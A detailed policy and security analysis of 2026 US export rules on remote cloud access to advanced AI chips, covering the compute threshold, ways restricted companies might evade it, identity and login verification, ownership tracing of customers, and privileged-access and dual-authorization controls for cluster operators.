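| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
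| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small installation by current standards. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 system draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, so 95 of them need slightly less than 1 megawatt before cooling. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The new threshold is also less than half of the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small orders, though that allowance covered shipments to one buyer, while the threshold covers access at a data center regardless of how many shipments filled it. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, fewer chips will be needed to reach it as chips get faster.

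As the law firms describe it, the threshold depends on how much computing capacity a company rents, regardless of how long it rents it. A restricted company that rents 757 H100s for a year gets about 6.6 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one that rents 758 for a day gets about 18,000 chip-hours and crosses it. Capacity is a reasonable measure if the worry is large training runs, which need many chips at once, but a poor measure of how much computing a company can accumulate over time.

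An operator cannot get under the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites whose networks let them work as a single pooled resource. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at these sites, which suggests that dividing the chips among several Chinese customers would not get an operator under the threshold either.

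A restricted company might get around the threshold by renting from unrelated operators. If it rented 700 H100s from each of three operators whose data centers have no connection, it would have 33 million TPP in total, and none of the operators would have crossed the threshold. The company would struggle to train one large model across the three sites because no fast network links them. But it could use all of them to run a finished model for its customers, since that work splits up easily.

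The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported. National Law Review notes that a restricted company can still rent from an American data center without violating the rule.

The rules also make an exception for recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The data center must provide the computing power to restricted companies "exclusively" for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The exception may be hard to police, because the same chips can run a recommendation system one day and train a language model the next, and an access log that recorded only who had logged in would not show the change.

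### What sellers and operators have to find out

The November rule enforces the threshold mainly by making the seller responsible for what it knows. A seller that wants to show it did not know of a forbidden use has to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

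If the data center will not or cannot supply the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Missing information can therefore stop a sale, which gives the seller a reason to ask for it. Previously, a seller that asked no questions had less to explain later.

The presumption is less effective against buyers who lie than against buyers who don't answer. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that executives at the supposed buyer helped write the false records. A company like that would have filled in the questionnaire and attached a customer list, so the seller would have had documents to show BIS and the presumption would not have applied. However, a false answer does leave evidence that prosecutors can use later.

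BIS also extended the rule to access through intermediaries. Holland & Knight explains that the rule can apply when the data center's customer is not a restricted company but is training AI models for one or supplying one with models. To comply fully, a seller would need to know something about the business of its customer's customer. The next section covers how a seller or operator can trace ownership that far and how reliable the result is.

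After delivery, responsibility passes to whoever holds the chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, which needs its authorization. According to WilmerHale, this rule covers operators that had no part in importing the chips, including American companies' data centers abroad. In certain cases, a seller that ships without a license must warn the buyer about this rule, according to The Legal 500. It must also tell the buyer to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance, according to National Law Review.

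Data centers that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. A pending application does not appear to be enough. The Vanguard USA reports that data centers that miss the deadline risk restrictions on future exports to them.

These rules do not directly address logins. National Law Review's summary describes duties to collect and keep records of customer checks, warn buyers, seek authorization and file reports. It mentions no duty to authenticate users in a particular way, restrict administrator access or keep access logs, and neither WilmerHale nor Holland & Knight describes one. BIS appears to have left those choices to the operator.

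This affects the routes that Guccione worries about most. If a thief uses a customer's stolen password, or an administrator quietly lends out servers, the operator probably does not "know" that a restricted company is using its chips, and may have broken no rule. The operator has ordinary business reasons to stop theft, but the rule gives it little additional incentive.

Detailed logs could be a liability for an operator under a knowledge-based standard. A log that shows months of connections from a Chinese company's network is good evidence that the operator knew, or should have known, who was connecting. The EAR allow BIS to infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so an operator could not safely switch off its records after a warning. But an operator that never kept detailed records, when no rule required them, would be in a stronger position. A rule requiring logs would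 remove this advantage.

BIS sometimes requires audits, but as part of a settlement after a violation. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking machines to China through South Korea. The penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the most the law allows. BIS also required the company to audit its compliance program several times and certify the results every year. Guccione would require audits like these before a company receives the hardware.

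### The older control and the 50 percent test

BIS also used the preamble of the November rule to reinterpret a control from October 2023. That control requires a license when advanced chips are "for an entity" that is a restricted company. Most companies took this to mean the buyer or the recipient. BIS now says the phrase also covers a restricted company that pays for the chips indirectly, or that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center. Primary means using more than 50% of the total computing power.

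The two tests catch different data centers. Some examples with H100s:

- A site has 200 chips and rents 120 of them to a restricted company. That is only 1.9 million TPP, far below the new threshold, but it is 60% of the site, so the older control applies.
- A site has 10,000 chips and rents out 800. That is 8% of the site, but at 12.7 million TPP it is over the new threshold.
- A site has 1,500 chips and rents out 700. That is 47% of the site and 11.1 million TPP, so neither test applies.

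An operator that wants to serve Chinese customers and avoid licensing would presumably design its service to fit the last case. To show that it had remained within that case, it would need reliable figures for each customer's share of its capacity over time. Its allocation records could provide these figures, but outsiders would have no easy way to check them.

BIS maintains that the older control "is not, and has never been limited" to direct recipients. If so, some rentals that researchers and companies had treated as legal since 2023 were violations, and BIS advises companies in that position to disclose the violations voluntarily. National Law Review mocks this as a rule that turns out to have existed for years without anyone noticing. The complaint seems fair, because in 2025 BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule without replacing it with anything on remote access, and companies signed contracts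 and built data centers on that basis.

### License requirements by country

The license requirement mentioned earlier for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil comes from the same rule and applies regardless of how the chips will be used. BIS described these countries as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Department can add others. The requirement lets BIS ask about the buyer before the chips leave, a chance it did not have when servers went to Kuala Lumpur, allegedly on their way to China.

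The exception for American buyers also covers foreign companies with an American ultimate parent, but it applies only if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the following month. BIS could use these reports to build a fairly good register of who received which chips, but the register would not record removals or remote users.

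It is less clear whether the rule also requires a license for chips going to the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight writes that it does, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities, but other law firms' summaries list only the five countries.

The likely explanation is a decision BIS announced in July 2026. It moved the UAE out of a country group whose members need a license for advanced chips, and approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive such chips without a license. The move alone would have lifted the license requirement for every buyer in the country. A requirement specific to the UAE would restore it for everyone except the approved entities, and a lawyer could reasonably leave that requirement out of a list of newly controlled countries. If this is right, the UAE arrangement resembles the abandoned Diffusion Rule in that BIS chooses trusted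 recipients in advance and everyone else has to apply.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Computing time is not obviously an item, and BIS said in a 2009 opinion that selling it involves no export. WilmerHale therefore says the November rule appears to expand BIS's authority to cover a service that foreign companies provide from foreign data centers, and considers it unclear whether the act supports all of that expansion.

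BIS also weakened its own position by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict access to AI chips and other technology through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS may simply have wanted to remove doubt about its existing authority, but an opponent in court would certainly cite its support for the bill.

BIS responds that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", a statement The Vanguard USA quotes from TechCrunch. The rule attaches the license requirement to the hardware. A seller needs a license to ship a chip to a certain kind of data center, and an operator needs one to change the purpose of a chip it already has. Because a transfer under the EAR can occur without the chip moving, BIS can argue that it is regulating the chip, as it always has.

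This argument is strongest for new shipments. BIS has long required licenses for otherwise license-free goods when the seller knows they will help a nuclear or missile program, and a control on chips for a forbidden kind of data center works the same way. The argument is weaker when an operator already has the chips and signs up a Chinese customer. The chips stay in the same racks and the same company keeps renting them out, so BIS has to argue that a new customer is a new end use.

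The 90-day deadline looks weakest. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition a license would lift for these data centers. BIS also did not define the "significant" computing power that triggers the duty, though it seems to have meant the 12 million TPP threshold.

A lawsuit would still be difficult. The 2018 act exempts BIS's work under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal rules, so a challenger would need a narrower claim, such as that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers. A foreign operator might also not want to sue the agency that decides whether it gets its next shipment of chips. Most operators need a steady supply of new chips, which is probably a stronger reason for them to comply than the legal theory.

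It is unclear how firmly BIS will apply the rule. Its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually attribute their own rules to others, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS reviews license applications case by case, so it could approve many of them if it is reluctant to apply the rule, or almost none if it strongly supports it.

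The Remote Access Security Act had some support from both parties but had not become law by November 18, 2026. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so if the current one does not pass it before January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The act would settle much of the argument over authority, but BIS would still have to write a later rule specifying how operators must check logins and what they must log. The Chip Security Act, a separate proposal, concerns where chips are and would not address who logs in to them.

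## Checking who is using the chips

A rule on logins would first have to specify what operators should check, because "who is using the chips" can mean three things. Authentication checks that the person or machine logging in is the one that opened the account. Identity proofing establishes who that person is in real life. Operators can also trace who owns and controls the customer to find out which company ultimately benefits from the computing.

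Guccione's proposal deals mostly with authenticating users, while BIS's rules are about companies. For example, the November 2026 rule counts a Singaporean engineer's account at an Alibaba subsidiary toward the threshold, but not a Chinese engineer's account at an ordinary French company.

The usual reference for authentication and identity proofing is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards agency in the US Commerce Department. NIST released the current version in July 2025 for federal agencies, and companies may adopt it voluntarily. The guidelines use "person" only for human beings, so they do not cover company ownership. They also do not explicitly cover machines logging in to other machines, a serious omission for AI clusters, where most of the work runs with nobody at a keyboard.

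### Enrollment

Identity proofing happens when someone opens an account. The applicant presents evidence, such as a passport. The operator checks that the document is genuine and that its details match a reliable source, and then that it belongs to the person presenting it. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* has three levels:

- Level 1 takes one document. The applicant can show that it is theirs by, for example, returning a code that the operator sends to an address linked to the document. Comparing faces is optional.
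- Level 2 takes two documents, at least one of them strong, or a single document that the operator can verify cryptographically, such as a passport with a chip. Someone enrolling remotely has to prove ownership of every document.
- Level 3 requires the applicant to appear on site before a trained agent, who may be in the room or on video through a kiosk that the operator controls. The operator takes a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint, and keeps it. Normally it also hands over the first login device on the spot.

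At every level, the operator sends a notice to a confirmed address, so that a person may find out if someone else has used their identity.

Remote enrollment is increasingly vulnerable to impostors who feed a prepared video into the enrollment software in place of the live camera feed. NIST added controls against this and against deepfakes in the 2025 version of its digital identity guidelines. It also lists in-person enrollment among the defenses against someone manipulating or pressuring an applicant.

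Meeting people in person is expensive for a government website with millions of users, but much less so for a rented cluster. A company training a model on several hundred H100s may have only a few dozen engineers who need to log in, and the operator could enroll all of them at level 3 in a few days.

Checking an engineer's passport would confirm her identity but not her employer. The usual proof of employment is a letter or an email address from the customer, which is the party the operator is trying to check.

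### Login

The operator needs to recognize account holders when they return. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) also sets three levels for this. Most of the time limits below are recommendations, but the 12-hour limit is mandatory for anyone who claims level 3.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | One factor, such as a password | Two factors | Two factors, one of them a key that cannot leave its device |
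| Phishing-resistant login | Optional | Operator must offer it | Mandatory |
| Full new login | Every 30 days | Every 24 hours | Every 12 hours |
| Cut-off when idle | None | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

Phishing resistance does more than any other item in the table to protect against credential compromise. In a typical attack, a thief copies the operator's login page and lures an engineer to it. The engineer types a password and a six-digit code from a phone, and the thief enters both on the real page within seconds. This works because nothing ties the code to the page where the engineer typed it.

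A phishing-resistant security key uses a secret that depends on the site's verified web address. A fake login page has a different address, so a thief can't use the key's answer to log in to the real site. A stricter method, used by US government smart cards, ties the answer to one particular encrypted connection. Neither method relies on the engineer noticing that the page is fake.

At level 3 the key also has to stay inside protected hardware. This rules out passkeys that sync between a person's phone and laptop, because syncing copies the key. A thief would need both the device and the PIN or fingerprint that unlocks it.

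A thief may find it easier to get a key by claiming to be an engineer who has lost hers. Strong keys add little protection if the operator will replace them after a phone call. For an account with the strongest enrollment and login, Temoshok and colleagues require the operator to compare the person's biometrics with the sample it kept, and to notify the account holder.

These measures protect an engineer who does not want to share access. Temoshok and colleagues write that the login levels do not protect against one who does, and that there are "very few technical controls that can detect and prevent such willful collusion". An engineer at a permitted customer could mail her security key and its PIN to Shenzhen. A fingerprint lock would make that harder, but she could still log in herself and run whatever code a restricted company sent her.

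### Device checks and repeated checks

In a zero-trust system, the operator checks more than whether a user has a valid key. NIST's 2020 guidance, *Zero Trust Architecture*, divides access control among three components. A policy engine decides whether to allow each request, based on the person's identity, the state of their device and other available signals. A policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path to the machines. An enforcement point on that path monitors the connection and can end it.

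The device check might test whether the laptop holds a certificate from the operator and whether its software is up to date. A stolen key would then fail on the thief's own computer. The check does not depend on who owns the company that bought the laptop.

After login, several events can prompt a new check. A time limit in the table may run out, or the user may ask for something that needs a higher login level, such as adding an account. The system may also detect something unusual, such as a new device, an unexpected location, or typing that doesn't match the user's normal rhythm. Temoshok and colleagues advise the operator to respond by asking for a new login, ending the session or alerting its staff.

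They make this monitoring optional and advise against constantly asking users for their credentials. People who are asked constantly find workarounds, such as software that remembers the PIN for them. So the "continuous verification" that Guccione wants would mostly be background monitoring, with only occasional requests to the user.

Ending a session may not cut off all of a user's access. After login, the user's browser holds a temporary secret, usually in a cookie, that stands in for the key. The operator ends the session by no longer accepting that secret. If the customer's engineers log in through their own company's identity system, there are two separate sessions, and ending one leaves the other running. Programs may also hold access tokens that remain valid long after the person has left.

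An AI training job can run for weeks without anyone staying logged in, so a 12-hour limit ends the engineer's connection but not the job. The hypothetical thief who used 64 H100s for 72 hours would have needed to log in only once.

To deal with this, an operator would have to link each job to the enrolled person who started it and have its scheduling software stop the job when that person loses access. Temoshok and colleagues require operators to promptly cancel the login devices of any user who no longer meets the conditions for an account. Because the guidelines contain little about machine accounts, each operator must work out how to extend this requirement to running jobs.

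### What an IP address shows

Operators can also see the IP address of each connection, which identifies the network it came through. Commercial databases match most addresses to a country. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests geo-fencing, or blocking connections from certain places, as one way for buyers of licensed chips to keep out forbidden users.

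IP addresses are useful for catching customers who are careless about hiding their location. If a customer claims that its engineers all work in Jakarta but half of the connections come from Shenzhen, the operator has a reason to ask questions. The same is true if one account connects from Jakarta and Frankfurt within an hour, or if the connections come from rented servers rather than an office.

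But the address belongs to the last visible network on the route, and users can choose that network. Someone in Shenzhen can rent a small server in Jakarta and connect through it, and the operator will see a Jakarta address. Temoshok and colleagues therefore allow an unexpected location to trigger extra checks but do not accept location as proof of identity.

Even an accurate location doesn't reliably show whether a user is restricted. A geo-fence would have let in the Chinese engineers who reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives, because they would have connected from Malaysia. It would lock out a French company's engineer on a business trip to Shanghai, although neither the engineer nor the company is restricted.

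### Tracing a customer's ultimate parent

The seller is legally required to ask who owns a data center's customers, but the operator has to find the answer. This work resembles the know-your-customer checks that banks do. A bank, however, usually looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whereas BIS's threshold depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered.

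The operator starts with the customer's exact legal name and registration number and looks up its shareholders in the company registry. If a shareholder is another company, the operator looks up that company's shareholders too, and so on to the top. Then it has to find out where the top company has its headquarters, which may not be where it is registered.

The search can fail at any step. Many registries list only direct shareholders, and many accept what a company files without checking it. Some countries don't publish shareholders at all, so a holding company there can end the search. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their beneficial owners to the federal government, which makes American customers harder to check. The CBS investigation mentioned earlier found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing advanced chips to others.

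Someone can also control a company without being listed as a shareholder. A lender may be able to dictate decisions, a contract may give an outsider the profits, or one person may hold shares in their own name for another. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix may be an example. If Alibaba secretly funded it, as CNBC reported, even a complete and accurate list of its shareholders might not have included Alibaba.

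Some cases are unclear even when the operator knows all the facts. Suppose a Chinese founder moves to Singapore and sets up a new company there with no Chinese parent, but leaves most of the staff in China. Whether the company is headquartered in China depends on what counts as a headquarters, and BIS has said it wants to catch restructurings and spinoffs.

Ownership can also change during a contract, so an operator that checks customers only when they sign up would miss a customer's sale to a Chinese buyer six months later. The operator could require customers to report changes of ownership, and repeat its own ownership search every few months for anyone renting a large number of chips. The repeat search matters more, because a customer that wants to hide a sale will not report it.

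### Three customers with one parent

Suppose that three customers rent H100s at the same data center. One company is registered in Singapore, another in Malaysia and the third in the United Arab Emirates. The first two rent 300 chips each and the third rents 200. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the figures are:

| Customer | Chips | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore company | 300 | 4,749,600 |
| Malaysian company | 300 | 4,749,600 |
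| Emirati company | 200 | 3,166,400 |
| Total | 800 | 12,665,600 |

Each customer is far below the 12 million threshold. If none of them is a restricted company, the total doesn't matter, and the operator can rent them as many chips as it likes.

Now suppose one Chinese company owns all three. The data center is then providing 12,665,600 TPP to restricted companies, which is 665,600 over the threshold. A seller that knows this needs a license to ship additional advanced chips there, and the operator may need authorization for the chips it already has.

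The operator's security system would show nothing wrong. The engineers are employees with genuine passports, and they log in with their own keys and laptops from the offices listed in their contracts. Nobody has stolen a login or exceeded their permissions. Requiring the highest levels of identity and login checks for every account would make the records look more legitimate without revealing a problem.

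Only the ownership check can find the breach, and only if it traces all three companies to China. If the operator traces the Singapore and Malaysian companies but misses the Emirati one, it counts 600 chips and 9,499,200 TPP and concludes that the total is within the limit. Any other pair gives a lower total.

Suppose the operator has an 80% chance of tracing each customer correctly and the three searches are independent. The chance that it gets all three right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The real chance is probably higher, because an operator that had traced two customers to the same parent would look harder at the third. It would be lower if all three companies belonged to a single holding company whose owners are secret, because the operator would then probably miss all of them.

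The three customers would not need to share a parent, since BIS appears to add up the access of all restricted companies at a site. This helps the operator a little, because it has to show only that each customer has a restricted parent, not that the customers are connected to each other.

### Resellers and customers who work for someone else

An operator may have no dealings with the end users. For example, it may rent 1,000 chips to a reseller, which rents them out in smaller blocks under its own brand. The operator then sees one customer with a clean ownership record. According to National Law Review, a chip seller has two layers of due diligence under the November rule. Each reseller in the chain adds another.

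Every layer depends on paperwork from the layer below it. An operator can improve on this by requiring resellers to register each end customer separately, with that customer's ownership documents, instead of using one shared account. Resellers will dislike giving their customer list to a company that could approach those customers directly. The Legal 500 also points out that workloads may move between connected facilities and that customers may share machines, so a list of names may not show how much computing each customer received.

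A customer that trains models on behalf of someone else is harder to catch. Suppose a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners rents 800 H100s, and a restricted Chinese company pays it to train a model and send over the weights. The identity and ownership checks would all give correct results, but the restricted company would still get the model.

The November rule covers this if the seller has reason to know of it. According to Holland & Knight, it also covers customers that provide models to a restricted company, and that category could be very wide. Read literally, the rule might cover an ordinary AI company that sells a model to many clients, one of which has a Chinese parent. It is also unclear whether a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is providing the model to Chinese companies.

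An operator has few ways to detect such an arrangement. Its billing system shows how much computing the customer used, and perhaps that the usage looks like one large training run, but not whom the model is for. The better clues are commercial, such as a small company with no products of its own and no obvious source of money signing a contract for 800 chips, with payments coming from an unfamiliar third party. A bank would recognize these warning signs, but a cloud company's sales staff may take the company for a good customer.

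### How often ownership checks fail

The best evidence on ownership checks comes from firms that set up companies for other people. International standards against money laundering expect these firms to find out who their clients really are. For the 2012 study *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

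The study is old and did not test cloud companies, which may check a million-dollar customer more carefully than a formation agent checks one paying a few hundred dollars. It also measured only whether firms asked for documents. Some firms that asked would have accepted forgeries, so the share that would have caught a determined liar must be lower than the share that asked.

Governments have also struggled to stop criminals from hiding behind companies. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, reported in 2022 that fewer than one in ten of the countries it had assessed did this effectively. Operators that search company registries in countries with weak controls may therefore fail to find out who is really behind a customer.

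The semiconductor industry has had a large failure of its own. According to the House Select Committee on China, the Chinese technology group Huawei used a front company called Sophgo to obtain millions of controlled chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside finished chips) from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had a great deal to lose from a violation, and its own engineers handled the design. A data center operator usually knows less about what its customer is doing than TSMC did.

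Investigators can also reach different conclusions about the same company, as Nvidia and C4ADS did about Megaspeed. Both could be right if Nvidia looked at the direct shareholders and C4ADS traced ownership further up.

Signed declarations from customers add little to these checks. Morgan Lewis recommends them as a baseline, but notes that in recent enforcement cases they did not outweigh other signs that the customer was lying. They may be most useful as evidence afterward.

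Tracing ownership correctly is enough only when the rule is about ownership, and knowing a customer's ultimate parent helps much less with the military screening in the H200 rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) cites a CSET study of thousands of AI-related contracts from the Chinese military, in which close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. The letter argues for a law to restrict cloud access, but the figure is relevant regardless of the law's merits. An operator that screened Chinese customers for state ownership would let most of those suppliers through.

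The November rule avoids this problem by treating all companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent alike. This test is cruder and turns away many harmless customers, but an operator has some chance of applying it correctly.

### Cost and privacy

Lennart Heim and Janet Egan proposed an early version of these checks in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), a response to BIS. They argued that cloud access is easier to control than a chip because a provider can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut off access at any time. Cloud companies would check customers whose use exceeded a high threshold. The scheme would bar companies on blacklists such as the Entity List, but not China as a whole unless the risks became clearer. Heim and Egan did not estimate how often the checks would succeed.

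The obvious objection to these checks is their cost to providers and ordinary customers. To limit it, Heim and Egan supported starting at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That threshold would have exempted almost everybody. Running nonstop at their peak speed of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, 758 H100s would need about 4.2 years to perform that many.

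BIS's threshold is much lower, so operators have to check more customers. The 300/300/200 example also shows that they can't safely skip small customers. A restricted company could spread 758 chips over 95 subsidiaries with one eight-chip server each. Setting up that many subsidiaries would be a lot of trouble, but the company could easily set up five.

The burden still looks manageable for large customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost nearly $1.1 million a month, and a thorough ownership search would cost a small fraction of that. A customer with a single server would pay about $11,500 a month, so a search costing several thousand dollars would be hard to justify. A sensible operator would probably do a quick registry search on small customers and a full one on large ones, and check whether small customers share payment details, addresses or directors.

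Heim and Egan also worried that customers would move to providers in countries with looser rules if the United States acted alone. The November rule addresses part of this problem because it still applies to the chips once they are abroad. An operator that already has all the chips it needs, or buys Chinese ones, has less reason to cooperate.

In response to privacy concerns, Heim and Egan argued that checking usage requires no new intrusion because cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses for billing. This is fair, but ownership checks collect more, including identity documents and the structure of private companies. Level 3 enrollment adds fingerprints or face scans, and session monitoring adds people's locations and typing habits. Temoshok and colleagues require a privacy risk assessment before an operator monitors sessions in this way.

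Operators may not want their chip supplier to learn who their customers are, especially when that supplier also sells to their competitors. An independent firm could do the checks and give the supplier only the result, though BIS would have to accept the result as "sufficient information".

A customer can also stay under the threshold at each cloud company by splitting its work among several. Heim and Egan proposed that the companies could address this by comparing their lists of large customers through private set intersection. In a common version, each company scrambles its list with its own secret key, then uses that key to scramble the other's scrambled list. Entries that match after both rounds are on both lists, and neither company can read the rest.

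This could reveal the restricted company in the earlier example that rents 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators. However, the method matches only identical entries, so comparing customer names would find no match if the company used a different subsidiary at each operator. The operators would have to compare the names of ultimate parents instead, and that works only if each operator has already traced the ownership correctly.

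## Limiting what administrators can do

An operator usually stores what it has learned about who owns its customers in a database that its administrators can edit. By changing one field, an administrator could record a Chinese company's subsidiary as an independent Singaporean firm. The operator's systems would then stop counting that customer's chips toward the 12 million TPP threshold, although the customer's engineers would log in as before.

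Besides opening accounts for customers nobody has checked, administrators can divert computing power by raising a customer's quota, the largest number of chips it may use at once. They can also mark a working node (one server in the cluster) as broken, which takes it off the list of machines for rent, and then lend it to someone. If they switch off telemetry, the measurements each server sends about its load and power use, the lent node appears idle.

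The US General Services Administration's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022) advises federal agencies on managing privileged users. The term covers anyone who can reset passwords, change access rights or create accounts, including the help desk employee who replaces lost security keys and the manager who approves access requests. GSA tells agencies that they may find more privileged accounts than they expected.

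### One request through a PAM system

Suppose an existing customer orders 64 more H100s, and an administrator has to assign the customer eight more servers. Without privileged access management (PAM), she might use a permanent password that she shares with her colleagues and that works on every machine in the building.

With PAM, she reads the order in her everyday account, which has no special rights, and then logs in to the PAM system with a separate account in her own name. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* requires this separation and a phishing-resistant login.

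An administrator files a request that gives the order number, the customer and servers concerned, how long she needs access, and why. A colleague approves or refuses it. The colleague should check the order and the customer's ownership file, because an approval based only on whether the form is complete adds little protection.

Once he approves, the PAM system gives her the right, for say an hour, to change this one customer's allotment. GSA calls this just-in-time provisioning. She had no such right before the request, and she still has none over other customers' allotments.

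An administrator never sees the password or key for the system she is changing. The privileged access management (PAM) system keeps it in an encrypted vault, opens the connection itself and relays her commands. It can also change the password after each use. A thief who copies everything on her laptop will not find the password or key, and she cannot take it with her to another job.

The administrator's commands pass through the privileged access management (PAM) system, so it can block any that fall outside her request and record the rest, either as keystrokes or as a video of her screen. After an hour, the system closes the connection and removes her access rights, even if she hasn't logged out.

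Someone else then compares the recording with the request. GSA also recommends reviewing everyone's privileged rights at least every 30 days, and removing them within 24 hours when a person leaves or changes jobs. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) suggests reviewing the recent activity of anyone with sensitive access who resigns. This check has caught many breaches in the report's data.

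These controls work only if administrators have no other way to reach the servers. The servers must refuse administrator connections from outside the PAM system, because an old key left on a server would let someone bypass every step. Management controllers can also be used to bypass PAM unless the operator secures them separately.

Whoever administers the PAM system could also change its rules. GSA addresses this by separating duties, so that the people who run access controls do not also run the audit. The recordings need protection from both groups, since anyone who can edit them can remove evidence.

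### Service accounts, software agents and emergency accounts

Software makes most changes in a large cluster without a person filing a request. The scheduler assigns chips to jobs all day through a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program. No one could approve each assignment by hand, so the operator has to limit what the scheduler can do. For example, the operator could let it assign chips only within quotas that two people have approved. Someone who stole the scheduler's key could then misuse existing quotas but not create new ones.

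Service accounts attract thieves because their keys are often stored in files and nobody notices an unusual login. GSA cites the compromise of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, in which attackers took privileged credentials from one environment and used them in another. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping these keys in the vault, changing them often, and accepting each one only from the machine that needs it.

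Software agents, programs that choose which commands to run, are harder to limit because nobody can list their commands in advance. GSA counts "digital workers" with elevated rights as privileged users. An operator could give each agent its own account and a named person responsible for it, and require the same approval for its sensitive requests as for anyone else's. The operator should not let agents approve requests, because an administrator could then request chips and have an agent he controls approve the request.

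Emergency accounts, also called break-glass accounts, are for times when the PAM system is down or a delay would damage equipment. They have broad rights and need no approval, so a dishonest administrator has a reason to invent an emergency. A sensible operator would seal the password, alert several people whenever anyone uses it, and change it afterward. It could also set any change made through an emergency account, such as a new quota, to expire after a day unless a second person confirms it.

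### Actions that should need two people

Some commands are dangerous enough that no one should be able to run them alone. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the federal catalog that FedRAMP draws its requirements from, has several controls for this. The general one, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorized people to approve commands chosen by the organization before they run.

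myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* describes a related control for system changes, which requires two people with enough skill to judge whether a change is correct and holds both accountable. Tenable's *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization* gives an older version of a third control, which covers moving or deleting audit records.

None of these controls mentions AI chips. For a cluster, a reasonable list would be:

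| Action | Diversion it could allow | What the second person checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allotting chips to a new customer | Renting to a company that nobody has checked | The contract and the ownership file |
| Raising a customer's quota | Taking restricted companies past the threshold | The total TPP they would then have |
| Changing a customer's recorded owner | Hiding a restricted company from that total | Registry documents that support the change |
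| Moving a node out of the inventory | Selling a server or lending it out | The repair ticket and the server itself |
| Disabling telemetry or deleting logs | Running work that leaves no trace | The reason, and when it will be back on |
| Creating an administrator or editing the approval rules | Any of the above | The person's job and a manager's request |

Software can handle part of the quota check. If restricted companies already use 700 H100s at a site and an administrator tries to add 64 for one of them, the new total would be 764 × 15,832 = 12,095,648 TPP, which is over the threshold. The quota system could calculate this and refuse the change unless someone had entered a BIS license, which would be the kind of technical enforcement Guccione wants.

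But the sum is correct only if the owner field is. If the administrator first relabels a restricted company that has 100 chips as Singaporean, the total falls to 600 and the 64 chips go through. Changing an owner looks like clerical work, so an operator might easily leave it to one person in the billing department. These changes probably need the strictest check on the list, by a compliance employee who does not report to the sales team.

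The list of actions that need two people's approval has to stay short. Servers fail all the time in a cluster with thousands of chips, and if every repair needed a colleague's approval, colleagues would soon approve requests without reading them. An operator could let one person take a node out of service but require two to keep it out for more than a week or to let it leave the building. New customers and changes of ownership are rare enough that two people can review each one properly.

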